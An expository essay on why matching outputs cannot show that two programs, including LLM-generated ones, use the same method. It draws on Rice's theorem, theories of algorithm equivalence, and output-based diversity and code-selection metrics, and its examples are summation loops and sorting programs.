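# What identical outputs can and cannot show about whether two generated programs use the same method

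## What comparing outputs establishes

Two programs can return the same outputs through quite different steps. This matters more now that language models write a great deal of code, because people usually judge and compare that code by running it. For instance, benchmarks commonly score a model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a task. An *output-equality check* applies the same idea to a pair of programs. It runs both on the same inputs and counts them as the same if every output matches. The check takes little effort and works on programs in any language, even when nobody can read their source code.

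Even a simple task, adding up the integers from 1 to n, shows what the check misses. For n = 4, the answer is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Here are three Python programs for the task.

```
def loop(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total = total + i
    return total

def formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

def table(n):
    answers = {0: 0, 1: 1, 2: 3, 3: 6, 4: 10, 5: 15}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
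```

The loop starts from zero and adds each integer in turn. The formula multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. The table looks up answers that its programmer worked out beforehand for n = 0 to 5, and it returns 0 for any other n.

Suppose the tests are n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A program's *output vector* is the list of its outputs on a fixed list of inputs, in order. All three programs have the output vector (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15), so the output-equality check does not distinguish them. At n = 6, the loop and the formula return 21 and the table returns 0. The loop and the formula also agree for every larger n, but when n is a million, the loop does a million additions and the formula does three operations.

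There are two gaps between the test results and a claim about method. The *input gap* is the difference between agreement on the tested inputs and agreement on all inputs. The table has this problem, since it matches on the tested inputs but not on every input. The *procedure gap* is the difference between agreement on all inputs and agreement in the steps. The loop and the formula give the same output for every input but use different steps, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them.

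### From the tested inputs to all inputs

Two programs are *functionally equivalent* if they return the same output on every possible input. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) use this definition in a benchmark that asks language models whether two programs are equivalent. They point out that a test suite covers only finitely many inputs, while the possible inputs may be infinite. Adding tests does not solve this in principle, because a lookup table with 1,001 entries can pass every test from n = 0 to n = 1,000.

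"Every possible input" also needs a defined range. The loop and the formula agree on every whole number from zero up, which is the range the problem covers. At n = −3 they differ, because the loop has nothing to add and returns 0 while the formula returns 3. Integer size matters too. Python's integers grow as large as they need to, but many languages offer integers of a fixed size, and the largest unsigned 32-bit integer is 4,294,967,295. With integers of that size, the formula fails at n = 65,536. The product n(n + 1) overflows before the halving, so the program returns 32,768 instead of 2,147,516,416. The loop still returns the correct answer because the sum itself fits. Testing from 0 to 5 would not reveal either difference. From here on, n is a whole number from zero up and the integers are Python's.

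One differing output proves that two programs are not functionally equivalent, provided they are deterministic (they return the same output each time they get the same input). The single run at n = 6 is therefore enough to prove that the table and the loop are not equivalent. A matching output rules out a difference only on the input tested. Oza and colleagues had to work around this limit when they built their benchmark. They took human-written solutions to programming problems and edited them, sometimes in ways that break the program, such as turning a < b into a ≥ b, and sometimes in ways that should preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a variable throughout. They kept a breaking edit only if the edited program failed at least one test while the other program in the pair passed them all, which proves the two differ. They also ran every test on the harmless edits, but the reason to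 believe those programs are equivalent is the kind of edit made, since renaming a variable consistently cannot change what a program returns.

No tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are functionally equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written, such as "returns the sum of the integers from 1 to n". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can take an arbitrary program and decide, always correctly and in finite time, whether it has the property. (Rice stated the theorem for the set of values a program produces; textbooks usually state it for the whole input-output behaviour.)

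The summation example is enough to see why. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell, for any program at all, whether it is functionally equivalent to the loop. Pick any other program A and any input x for it, and write a new program T that does the following with its own input n:

1. Run A on x and throw away the result.
2. Return n(n + 1)/2.

If A eventually stops on x, then T is slow but returns the right sum for every n. If A runs forever, T never reaches its second line and returns nothing for any n. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on T to determine whether A stops on x. Doing this for arbitrary A and x is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program solves it, so the checker cannot exist.

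Rice showed that equivalence is still undecidable when a checker has to handle only programs that always return an answer. To see why, change T into a program U that runs A on x for only n steps, then returns n(n + 1)/2 if A is still running and n(n + 1)/2 + 1 if A has stopped. U always returns an answer, and it is equivalent to the loop exactly when A never stops, so a checker for U would again solve the halting problem. U is also hard to test. If A stops after ten billion steps, U gives the right sum for every n below ten billion and a wrong one from there on.

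If both programs always stop, comparing their outputs for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a difference if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and the matches found so far never rule out a later difference.

### When a few tests are enough

Rice's theorem rules out only a general method. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions," and the sum from 1 to n is one such function.

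In *A polynomial testing principle*, McBride describes using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the formula for this same sum as a doctoral student in Edinburgh. The mathematicians who taught the course were unimpressed. McBride's supervisor, Rod Burstall, then jokingly asked whether the students couldn't just put in three numbers and see that it works. McBride answered that putting in three numbers is a proof, because both sides of the equation are quadratic.

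The principle is that two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on the d + 1 inputs 0, 1, …, d agree everywhere. (A polynomial's degree is its highest power of n, so n(n + 1)/2 has degree 2.) McBride's proof works with differences. For a polynomial p, write Δp(x) for p(x + 1) − p(x), the jump from one value to the next. Taking differences lowers the degree by one, and the jumps add back up to the original:

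$$p(x) = p(0) + \sum_{i<x} \Delta p(i)$$

If p and q agree on 0, 1, …, d, they have the same starting value, and their jumps agree on 0, 1, …, d − 1. The jumps are polynomials of lower degree, so the same argument applies to them, and then to the jumps between the jumps, until only constants remain, which are equal if they agree at one point.

If a program's outputs follow a polynomial of degree at most 2, three consecutive outputs determine all the others. For example, the sum of the integers from 0 to n is 0, 1 and 3 at n = 0, 1 and 2. The differences between these values are 1 and 2, and the difference between those is 1. This second difference is constant in such a polynomial, so the next differences must be 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the next values must be 6, 10, 15 and 21.

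All of this leans on the degree bound, and the bound does not come from the outputs. For the formula, one multiplication of n by n + 1 gives degree 2. For the loop, one has to see that it adds up the terms i, which have degree 1, and that summing raises the degree by one. McBride built that rule into a proof written in the language Agda, which then confirms the summation formula by evaluating both sides at three points. (McBride also checks that the sum of the first n cubes is the square of the sum of the first n integers. Both sides have degree 4, so that takes five points.) Drop the bound and the conclusion goes with it. The stored table agrees with the loop at 0, 1 and 2 as well. So does the polynomial

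$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$$

which passes all six of the original tests and then returns 741 at n = 6. It has degree 6, and it would take seven inputs to catch it. Somebody has to look at the code, or know where it came from, to rule such programs out.

The same idea applies beyond polynomials. In *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000) call a set of inputs a *complete test data set* for a class of functions if any two different functions in the class give different outputs for at least one input in the set. They find such sets for several classes of recursive programs, meaning programs that compute the answer for n + 1 from the answer for a smaller input. One of their examples is a program that reverses a list. They reduce it to a program about lengths alone, identify its class from its form, and conclude that four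 lists, of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, are enough to decide whether the output always has the same length as the input. These four tests can prove that the program preserves length, but not that it reverses the list, since a program that returns the list unchanged would also pass.

*Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs*, by Ibarra and Moran, covers programs that perform only additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions in sequence, with no loops or branches. Over an infinite number system such as the rationals, a randomized algorithm can decide whether two of these programs are equivalent in time polynomial in their size. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is a program of this kind, but the loop is not.

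A limited number of tests can therefore show that two programs agree on every input, if we know what kind of programs they are. For the loop and the formula, three tests are enough.

### From all inputs to the procedure

Proving that the loop and the formula return the same output for every input does not show whether they use the same method. Any rule that decides "same method" or "different method" from outputs alone must give the same verdict when it compares the loop with an exact copy as when it compares the loop with the formula, because the outputs are identical in both cases. One of those verdicts is wrong, since the copy uses the loop's method and the formula does not. This is true however many tests are run and whichever tests are chosen.

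A *procedure*, or method, is the steps a program takes to get from input to output. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, remarks that "procedure" is as vague a word as "algorithm", and people disagree about when two programs count as the same algorithm. But the loop and the formula differ enough for this rough definition to tell them apart.

To compare steps one needs a record of them. The standard vocabulary of software engineering from ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) defines an execution trace as a record of the sequence of instructions a program executes. Current usage is a little wider, and an *execution trace* here means any time-ordered record of what a program did while running, such as the values of its variables or the commands it sent to a device. For n = 3, a trace of the arithmetic looks like this:

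| Step | Loop | Formula | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 | fetch the entry for 3, which is 6 |
| 2 | add 1, total = 1 | 3 × 4 = 12 | |
| 3 | add 2, total = 3 | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 | |
| 4 | add 3, total = 6 | | |

All three columns end in 6, and above that last entry they have almost nothing in common.

A trace shows only what someone chose to record. *CWM* (2025) introduces a language model trained partly on traces of running Python code. These traces pair each executed line with the local variables before and after it, and leave out global variables and effects outside the program. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the same format as a chain of actions and states, where the action is the statement executed and the state is the resulting set of variable values. In that format, the formula is a single action because it is one line, so the 4 and the 12 in the table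 above never appear.

Whether two programs appear to use the same method can even depend on the level at which they are examined. *When compilers surprise you* (2025), by the C++ developer Godbolt, gives an example that uses nearly this same sum. Godbolt wrote an ordinary loop that adds up the numbers below a given value v, and ran it through two compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the processor. GCC kept a loop but made it add two numbers on each pass. Clang replaced the loop with instructions that check that v is positive and then calculate v(v − 1)/2 directly, in a handful of operations however large v is. The method is a loop in the source code, but in the processor's instructions it is a loop in one case and a formula in the other. A claim that two programs share a procedure therefore has to specify a level, such as source lines, variable values or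 machine instructions.

### The same method with different outputs

Two programs can also produce different outputs when their methods are nearly the same. If the loop uses `range(1, n)` instead of `range(1, n + 1)`, the program stops one step early. For n = 3, the total goes 0, 1, 3 and the program returns 3, so its trace is the original trace without the last addition. Its output vector on the six tests is (0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10), which matches the correct one only at n = 0.

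An output-equality check on those six tests therefore groups the loop with the table, which shares no steps with it, and separates the loop from its near-twin. Whether the near-twin uses the same procedure depends partly on the definition. In Yanofsky's scheme, all programs for one algorithm compute the same function, so the early stop makes the near-twin a different algorithm. A teacher marking the two programs would more likely say that the student had the right method but got the end of the range wrong. On the teacher's reading, matching outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared method.

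### Who needs to know the method

Plenty of people don't. Someone who wants the sum of the integers up to 100 can use any program that returns 5,050.

Running time is the most familiar reason to care whether two programs use the same method. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2026) gives the example of a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A good algorithm finds it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. A program that tries every possible set of links returns the same result, but on a sizable network it would take longer than a human lifetime.

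Maintenance is probably a more common case. If the specification changes so that the sum should skip multiples of 7, a programmer can add one line to the loop but would have to replace the formula with a newly derived one.

Engineers who run two programs side by side to catch mistakes need the programs to use different methods. Two copies of the 32-bit formula would both return 32,768 at n = 65,536, so comparing them would miss the error that comparing the formula with a loop would have exposed.

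In teaching, the method is often the point of the exercise. A student who submits a formula for an exercise on loops has a correct program but hasn't practised loops. Outputs also can't show whether a language model has found a new algorithm or only a new way of writing an old one, since a correct new algorithm for an old problem returns the same outputs as the old one.

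## Whether "the same algorithm" has a precise meaning

Outputs cannot show whether two programs share a method, so a test for that has to examine something else. To judge such a test, we need to know which pairs of programs it should count as the same. The loop and the formula are easy to classify, but many pairs are harder, and logicians and computer scientists disagree about whether any precise rule can classify every pair.

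In a panel discussion on the future of logic, the logician Richard Shore asked for a definition under which two programs, perhaps in different languages, can express the same algorithm, while other programs for the same function express different ones. Shore listed this among three problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky".

### Algorithms as classes of programs

Shore was asking for an *equivalence relation*. This is a rule for calling things the same that has three properties:

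- Reflexivity: everything is the same as itself.
- Symmetry: if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A.
- Transitivity: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

A rule with these properties sorts programs into groups, called equivalence classes, with every program in exactly one class. An algorithm could then be one of these classes.

The idea goes back at least to Milner (1971). *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* defines what it means for one program to simulate another and treats two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. This equivalence ignores details such as how a program controls the order of its steps and how it represents its data. Milner called the resulting classes only "approximations to the algorithms" that the programs express. The stronger claim, that some equivalence relation captures exactly what people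 mean by "the same algorithm", is now called *Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis*.

Yanofsky explains the idea with fractions. The pairs of integers (3, 5) and (6, 10) are different, but 3/5 and 6/10 are the same number, which mathematicians define as the class of all such pairs. In the same way, the mergesort algorithm would be the class of all programs that implement mergesort. For example, two programs belong in the same class if they differ only in the order of two unrelated tasks, or if one repeats a step n times in a loop while the other repeats it n − 1 times and then does it once more after the loop. By this rule, a summation loop that stops at n − 1 and then adds n separately is the same algorithm as the original loop.

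Every such relation lies between two extremes. Under the strictest, no two different programs are the same, so renaming the variable `total` creates a new algorithm. Under the loosest, all programs for one function are the same, so the loop and the formula are one algorithm. Hardly anyone uses "algorithm" in either sense. Yanofsky chooses a relation in between, partly because its rules give the classes a tidier algebra than the programs have, and concedes that the choice is "really a subjective decision".

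### The argument that no relation will do

In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no equivalence relation on programs matches the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm". They consider only deterministic programs that do a limited amount of work in each step and do not interact with anything while running. This restriction strengthens their case, because a relation that worked for all programs would also work for these.

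Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the division comes out even. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, which takes the smaller number away from the larger until the two are equal. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. For instance, 48 is 12 more than 2 × 18 but only 6 less than 3 × 18, so this version uses 6 where the division version uses 12. All three versions find that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6:

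| Version | Pairs of numbers along the way |
|---|---|
| Division | (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) |
| Subtraction | (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6), (6, 6) |
| Nearest multiple | (48, 18), (18, 6) |

One could reasonably call the division and subtraction versions different algorithms, since subtraction takes more steps and a child who hasn't learned to divide can do it. But most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm". They use that name for the nearest-multiple version too, even though here it shares only the first pair with the division version.

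Translating both versions into a very simple programming language does not settle whether they are the same algorithm. Suppose we write both for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, and represent each number as a row of strokes. The natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions can become the same program. Anyone who thinks they are different algorithms would then have to say that this program expresses two algorithms, which conflicts with reflexivity. Blass and colleagues avoid the problem by using abstract state machines, a notation in which the programmer can make division a single step or spell it out.

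The answer can also depend on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose program Q computes g(x) from a text x, and program P computes f from the result. Each runs in time proportional to the length of its input and needs very little memory (an amount that grows with the logarithm of the length). Blass and colleagues describe two ways to combine them into a program for f(g(x)):

1. Run Q, store all of g(x), and then run P on it. This is fast, but the stored text can be as long as the input.
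2. Run P straight away. Each time P needs a character of g(x), run Q from the beginning to produce that character, and keep nothing else. This needs little memory, but the time grows with the square of the input length.

The two programs count as different algorithms if memory is scarce, but the difference may be only an implementation detail if time and memory are both plentiful. The same person could reasonably give either answer on different occasions.

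Blass and colleagues ask whether even one person's judgements of sameness, made for one purpose, form an equivalence relation. Their doubts are mostly about transitivity. In one of their examples, Blass alphabetizes exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by insertion (placing each paper where it belongs among those already sorted), and then merging the piles two at a time. With 64 papers, the piles could hold 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 papers each. The pile size seems to be a matter of convenience, but piles of one give mergesort and a single pile of 64 gives insertion sort, which are two different well-known algorithms.

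Doubling a pile is arguably not a small change, but their quicksort example has smaller steps. Quicksort picks an element of the list, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then does the same to each side. A common version stops dividing once a stretch has M or fewer elements, and finishes with one insertion sort over the whole list. For a list of 1,000 elements, M = 1 is ordinary quicksort and M = 1,000 is ordinary insertion sort. Few people would say that going from M = 10 to M = 11 creates a new algorithm. But if none of the 999 such changes does, then by transitivity quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, even though on a randomly ordered list of this length quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average and insertion sort about 250,000.

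This is the puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. To escape it, we can accept that the two algorithms are the same, pick an exact value of M at which the algorithm changes, or give up transitivity. Accepting a surprising result is not absurd. *Intensional Constructed Numbers* (2017), which discusses what a formal definition of "algorithm" should achieve, warns that insertion sort and bubble sort might turn out to be the same. But those two take similar amounts of time, so the result is easier to accept than it would be for quicksort and insertion sort.

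The chain works only for a fixed number of items, as Blass and colleagues point out for the exam papers. With M = 1,000, the program still divides up a list of a million elements, so no fixed M turns quicksort into insertion sort for lists of every length. One could therefore distinguish the two by how they behave as lists grow. However, that rule would treat M = 10 and M = 1,000,000 as the same algorithm, so it would be of little use to someone whose lists have 1,000 elements, where the two settings behave differently.

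### Weaker relations

In *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) reply that people will inevitably disagree about sameness until someone defines it precisely, so such disagreement is weak evidence that it can't be defined. This is a fair answer to the Euclid example, but a less convincing one to the quicksort example, where one person's own judgements conflict.

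They propose a weaker form of Milner's hypothesis, in which a family of relations captures the notion of sameness to different degrees. To find a member of the family, they take programs that turn a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. The instructions can read or set one-bit registers, jump forward, or stop. Two programs count as the same if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

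- rewriting the program without changing its behaviour as it runs
- exchanging 0 and 1 throughout in a register that holds intermediate results
- renumbering those registers
- swapping two consecutive instructions whose order never matters.

Bergstra and Middelburg prove that programs related in this way compute the same function in the same number of steps. They extend the relation to languages with loops by translating programs into these simple instructions. Under the extended relation, a program that does long multiplication with loops counts as equivalent to a much longer one that writes out every repetition, as intuition suggests.

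Bergstra and Middelburg hoped that a looser relation would fit intuition better. Roughly, it replaces "the same behaviour" with "the same execution trace on every input". This turned out to be too loose. For example, a program might check whether its input bits satisfy a logical formula and output 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If no input satisfies the formula, the instruction to output 1 never runs, so changing it to output 0 leaves every trace the same. Yet they find it inconceivable that anyone would call the two programs the same algorithm. If they are right, even matching traces on all inputs would not prove that two programs use the same algorithm, because a trace leaves out what a program would have done in cases that never arise.

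Bergstra and Middelburg's approach keeps a true equivalence relation, but it covers only inputs of a fixed length and leaves some cases undecided even there. For example, setting an intermediate register just before the program stops cannot affect the output, but they are unsure whether replacing that instruction with one that does nothing would change the algorithm.

Yanofsky (2010) responds to the charge of subjectivity differently in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, by studying every relation from the strictest to the loosest instead of defending one. Each relation corresponds to a set of permitted swaps between programs that compute the same function. The strictest permits no swaps, and the loosest permits any. Someone comparing two programs still has to choose a relation.

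In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) proposes a definition that drops symmetry. An algorithm is a diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation, and a program implements the algorithm if it supplies code that carries out each operation. Any program that implements Euclid's algorithm with the remainder worked out by subtraction also implements the version in which that step is simply "take the remainder". The reverse is false, because a program can find remainders in other ways. Under this definition, one program implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others, so programs don't fall into separate classes.

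Under Seiller's definition, the loop and the formula both implement the one-step algorithm "output the sum from 1 to n", but only the loop implements "add each integer in turn". We therefore have to ask which descriptions fit both programs, instead of simply whether the programs are the same.

### A distance instead of a yes or no

Another option is to measure how far apart two programs are. Blass and colleagues remarked that programs have no natural measure of distance, and Doubrovinski has since constructed one. Doubrovinski was motivated by the question of when two proofs are essentially the same, which David Hilbert considered for his 1900 list of problems but left out.

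The distance is based on *transformations*, rules that turn any program into a program that computes the same function. Renaming variables is one example. The complexity K(s) of a transformation s is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. A chain of transformations leads from program i to program j, and its cost is the complexity of its most complex step. The distance is the cost of the cheapest chain:

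$$d(i,j) = \min_{s_1,\dots,s_n} \; \max_{1 \le m \le n} K(s_m), \qquad \text{where } s_n(\dots s_1(i)\dots) = j$$

Copying one program into another as a comment does not make every distance small. Suppose we start with program i, type program j into it as a comment, one character at a time, and then swap them, so that j is the active code and i is the comment. Typing each character is a simple transformation, but the swap is not, because a transformation must preserve the function of every program, including those in which the comment computes something different from the active code. By Rice's theorem, no rule can check in general whether the two compute the same function, so the rule for swapping would need built-in information about which programs it can safely swap, which makes it complex.

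Doubrovinski proves that the distances between programs for the same function have no upper limit. Only finitely many transformations have complexity C or less, so if no distance exceeded C, a computer could start with one program for the function, apply these transformations in every possible order, and eventually list all the programs for that function. No computer can produce such a list.

Only the most complex step in a chain counts, so a long chain of easy steps adds no more distance than one easy step. If A and B are within a given distance of each other, and so are B and C, then A and C are too. Each cut-off distance thus groups programs into classes, much as an equivalence relation would, although the symmetry holds only up to a constant. The small changes in the quicksort chain therefore don't add up. Each step is the same transformation, "add 1 to M in this quicksort program", so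 the limit it puts on the distance between M = 10 and M = 11 also applies to M = 1 and M = 1,000, which are 999 steps apart.

Short programs are another problem for Doubrovinski's suggestion that trivial rewrites need only simple transformations while real differences of method need complex ones. The rule "if the program is exactly i, replace it with j; otherwise leave it alone" transforms program i into program j, and describing it takes little more than describing i and j. The loop and the formula are each only a few lines long, so the distance between them must be small even though their methods differ. Several of the distance's properties also hold only up to an unspecified constant, which could be larger than the distance between two such programs.

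There is also no general way to calculate the distance. Doubrovinski proves that, for a function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can always estimate the distance to within a fixed margin or a fixed factor, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. It is an open question whether other distances would meet the same requirements.

### What a measurement has to specify

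A comparison of methods has to state its purpose as well as its level of detail. For example, two programs might sum the numbers from 1 to n, one with a loop that counts up and the other with a loop that counts down. For n = 3, the running totals are 0, 1, 3 and 6 when counting up, and 0, 3, 5 and 6 when counting down. A comparison of running totals would separate the two programs, but a teacher who wants to know whether students can write a loop would want to count them as the same.

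In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) make the same point about detail. They say one must choose a point on an "abstraction scale" that runs from Turing machines up to pseudocode, an informal notation for describing algorithms. They also list which kinds of sameness remain after some common edits. In the table below, a syntax tree represents a program's grammatical structure, and bytecode is the set of simpler instructions that a program in a language such as Python is translated into.

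| Edit | Same text? | Same syntax tree? | Same bytecode? | Same outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add an unnecessary calculation | No | No | Depends on compiler | Yes |
| Store an intermediate result | No | No | Depends on compiler | Yes |
| Reorder operations such as additions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change numerical precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

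(The syntax trees match after renaming only if the comparison ignores the names.)

None of these columns matches the ordinary idea of a method. Computing a² + b² as b² + a² changes the bytecode, but few people would call it a new algorithm. Matching outputs are too loose a test, as the loop and the formula show.

Sohail and Ali therefore describe each program by several measurements: whether its outputs agree with those of other programs, how its memory use and running time grow with the input, and which basic operations it uses. They used these measurements to group sorting programs automatically, and the groups matched the programmers' own labels, such as "bubble sort", with 79.1% accuracy. These labels name *algorithm families*, groups of programs that share a general method. They suit someone who wants to know which well-known sorting method a program uses, but someone studying how quicksort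 programs choose the element to divide around would need finer labels. The 79.1% accuracy is not evidence of how well the measurements would match those finer labels.

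## Metrics that treat identical outputs as the same meaning

Counting or grouping programs automatically requires a rule for when two programs are the same. Researchers who work with language models often choose the rule that is easiest to compute, and treat two programs as the same if their outputs match on a set of tests. They call such programs "semantically equivalent" or "functionally equivalent". This defines a program's meaning as the function it computes, or as much of that function as the tests reveal. The rule is good for some purposes, but the resulting numbers are misleading when read as a count of methods.

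### Counting different behaviours

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ask whether training a language model to give the answers people prefer makes its output less varied, as many earlier studies had found. Shypula and colleagues object that variety is worth little without quality, since random text is as varied as text can be. They measure variety only among usable outputs and call this *effective semantic diversity*.

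They made open-ended programming tasks by removing the question from programming-contest problems, which left a description of the input, an example input and the first line of a function. One prompt describes a list of entries with four real numbers each and asks for a function f that processes them, without saying what f should compute. Each model writes K = 32 programs for each of the 108 prompts.

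Every program g runs on the same test inputs t₁, …, t_L. The validity function V(g) is 1 if g runs without an error and returns something on every test input, and 0 otherwise. The semantic function S(g) is the program's output vector:

$$S(g) = (g(t_1), g(t_2), \dots, g(t_L))$$

Two programs are semantically equivalent if their output vectors are identical. An open-ended prompt has no correct answer, so validity does not require correctness. For example, a program that returns 7 for every input is valid.

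The first diversity formula divides the number of different output vectors among the valid programs by the total number of programs:

$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{|\{S(g) : V(g) = 1\}|}{K}$$

If 20 of the 32 programs are valid and they have 12 different output vectors between them, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

The second formula is the average distance over all pairs of programs:

$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} d(g_j, g_k)$$

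The distance d is 0 if both programs are invalid, 0 if both are valid and have the same output vector, and 1 otherwise.

Shypula and colleagues added this formula because the first one depends on the number of programs. If a model's programs show only two behaviours, each half the time, the first formula gives 2/10 = 0.2 for ten programs and 2/100 = 0.02 for a hundred. The second gives 0.56 and 0.51. As the number of programs grows, it approaches 0.5, the chance that two randomly chosen programs behave differently.

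As printed, the second formula also assigns a distance of 1 to any pair of one valid and one invalid program. If 16 of 32 programs crash and the other 16 all return the same outputs, 256 of the 496 pairs have distance 1 and the score is 0.52, even though there is only one usable behaviour. This does not affect the authors' comparison of valid programs, which includes no such pairs.

They tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families at several stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. Preference tuning trains it towards answers people prefer, either directly from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) or by reinforcement learning. The table gives effect sizes comparing preference-tuned models with supervised fine-tuned ones. Each is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and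 is positive when the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Preference tuning by | Valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.43 |
| Either | 0.97 | 0.77 | −1.30 |

The first two figures for DPO are not statistically significant. Preference-tuned models also had higher effective semantic diversity than base models (effect size 1.29) because more of their programs ran. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones, but their larger number of valid programs more than offset this.

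The last column compares the programs' syntax trees after replacing all variable names with standard ones. Shypula and colleagues designed this metric to respond to a change from a loop to recursion but not to a change of name, so it is closer to a measure of method than the output vectors are. It fell while effective semantic diversity rose. The fall does not prove that the preference-tuned models used fewer methods, since small rewrites also change a syntax tree, but the rise in effective semantic diversity is not evidence that they used more.

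### The same formulas on a fixed task

The output vectors suit open-ended prompts because the programs are free to compute different functions, and one differing output proves that two of them do. The count of distinct functions can therefore be too low but not too high. Shypula and colleagues note in a footnote that tests may miss an edge case on which two programs differ, but they find this tolerable because it would only "penalize" diversity. This argument covers the input gap but not the procedure gap, which matters little for open-ended prompts and a great deal once the prompt says what to compute.

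Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers, and ten correct programs use insertion sort, selection sort, bubble sort, mergesort, quicksort, heapsort, Shell sort, counting sort, radix sort and tree sort. All ten are valid and have the same output vector. The first formula gives 1/10, the lowest score that any set of ten programs can get if at least one is valid. All 45 pairs have distance 0, so the second formula gives 0. Here are the scores for that set and two others:

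| Ten programs | Methods | Functions | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different sorting algorithms | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ten copies of insertion sort | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Insertion sort, then add 0, 1, …, or 9 to every number | about 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Ten algorithms get the same scores as ten copies of one program, and ten near-copies that compute different functions get the highest scores possible.

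On a fixed task, a set of programs can score above the minimum only if some of them are wrong. If nine programs sort correctly and the tenth runs but sorts in reverse, the first formula rises to 2/10 and the second to 9/45, which is also 0.2. A model that made no mistakes would always get the minimum score, even if its programs used many different algorithms.

The software can also count programs that share a method as different because of how it records their outputs. Shypula and colleagues store each result together with its type. In Python, when n = 4, `n * (n + 1) // 2` returns the integer 10 and `n * (n + 1) / 2` returns the float 10.0, so the two programs would count as having different meanings.

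### Choosing an answer by agreement

Output vectors also help people choose one program from many attempts. A language model can quickly write a hundred candidate solutions, but often nobody has a list of correct outputs to test them against. One way to choose is to look for programs whose outputs agree. *UCoder* (2025) states the assumption behind this as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse", meaning that correct programs all return the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways.

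Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, use this idea in a procedure that can also decline to answer:

1. Ask a language model for n programs that solve the task.
2. Ask it for m test inputs, without the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input and record its output vector.
4. Put programs with identical output vectors in the same group.
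5. If the largest group contains at least a chosen share τ of the programs, return any program from it. Otherwise, abstain.

Grouping by output is the right choice here because the aim is to find a program with the right outputs. Suppose that of 100 programs for the sum from 1 to n, 30 use a correct loop, 30 use the formula, and 40 use a loop that stops one step early. The correct programs win by 60 to 40 if they are grouped by output. Any grouping by method that separates the loop from the formula splits the correct programs, so the group containing the 40 wrong programs wins.

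In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) found a small advantage in choosing programs by their outputs rather than their syntax. They had three Gemini 3-series models write 50 candidates for each of 164 short Python tasks. Grouping candidates by syntax tree, ignoring variable names, picked a correct program for 90.9% to 95.7% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 92.7% to 98.8% for the best rule based on outputs. They attribute the difference to programs that behave alike but have different structures, which grouping by syntax tree keeps separate.

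Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested their procedure on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. About 65% of those programs were wrong. When the threshold allowed 2% of returned answers to be wrong, the procedure answered 36.8% of the problems. With a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% and made no errors. These figures exclude seven problems that accept more than one correct output, because two correct programs can disagree on them. Including those problems lowered the share answered at the 2% threshold to 31.1%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds on the same problems they used to measure errors, so the error rate could well be higher on new problems.

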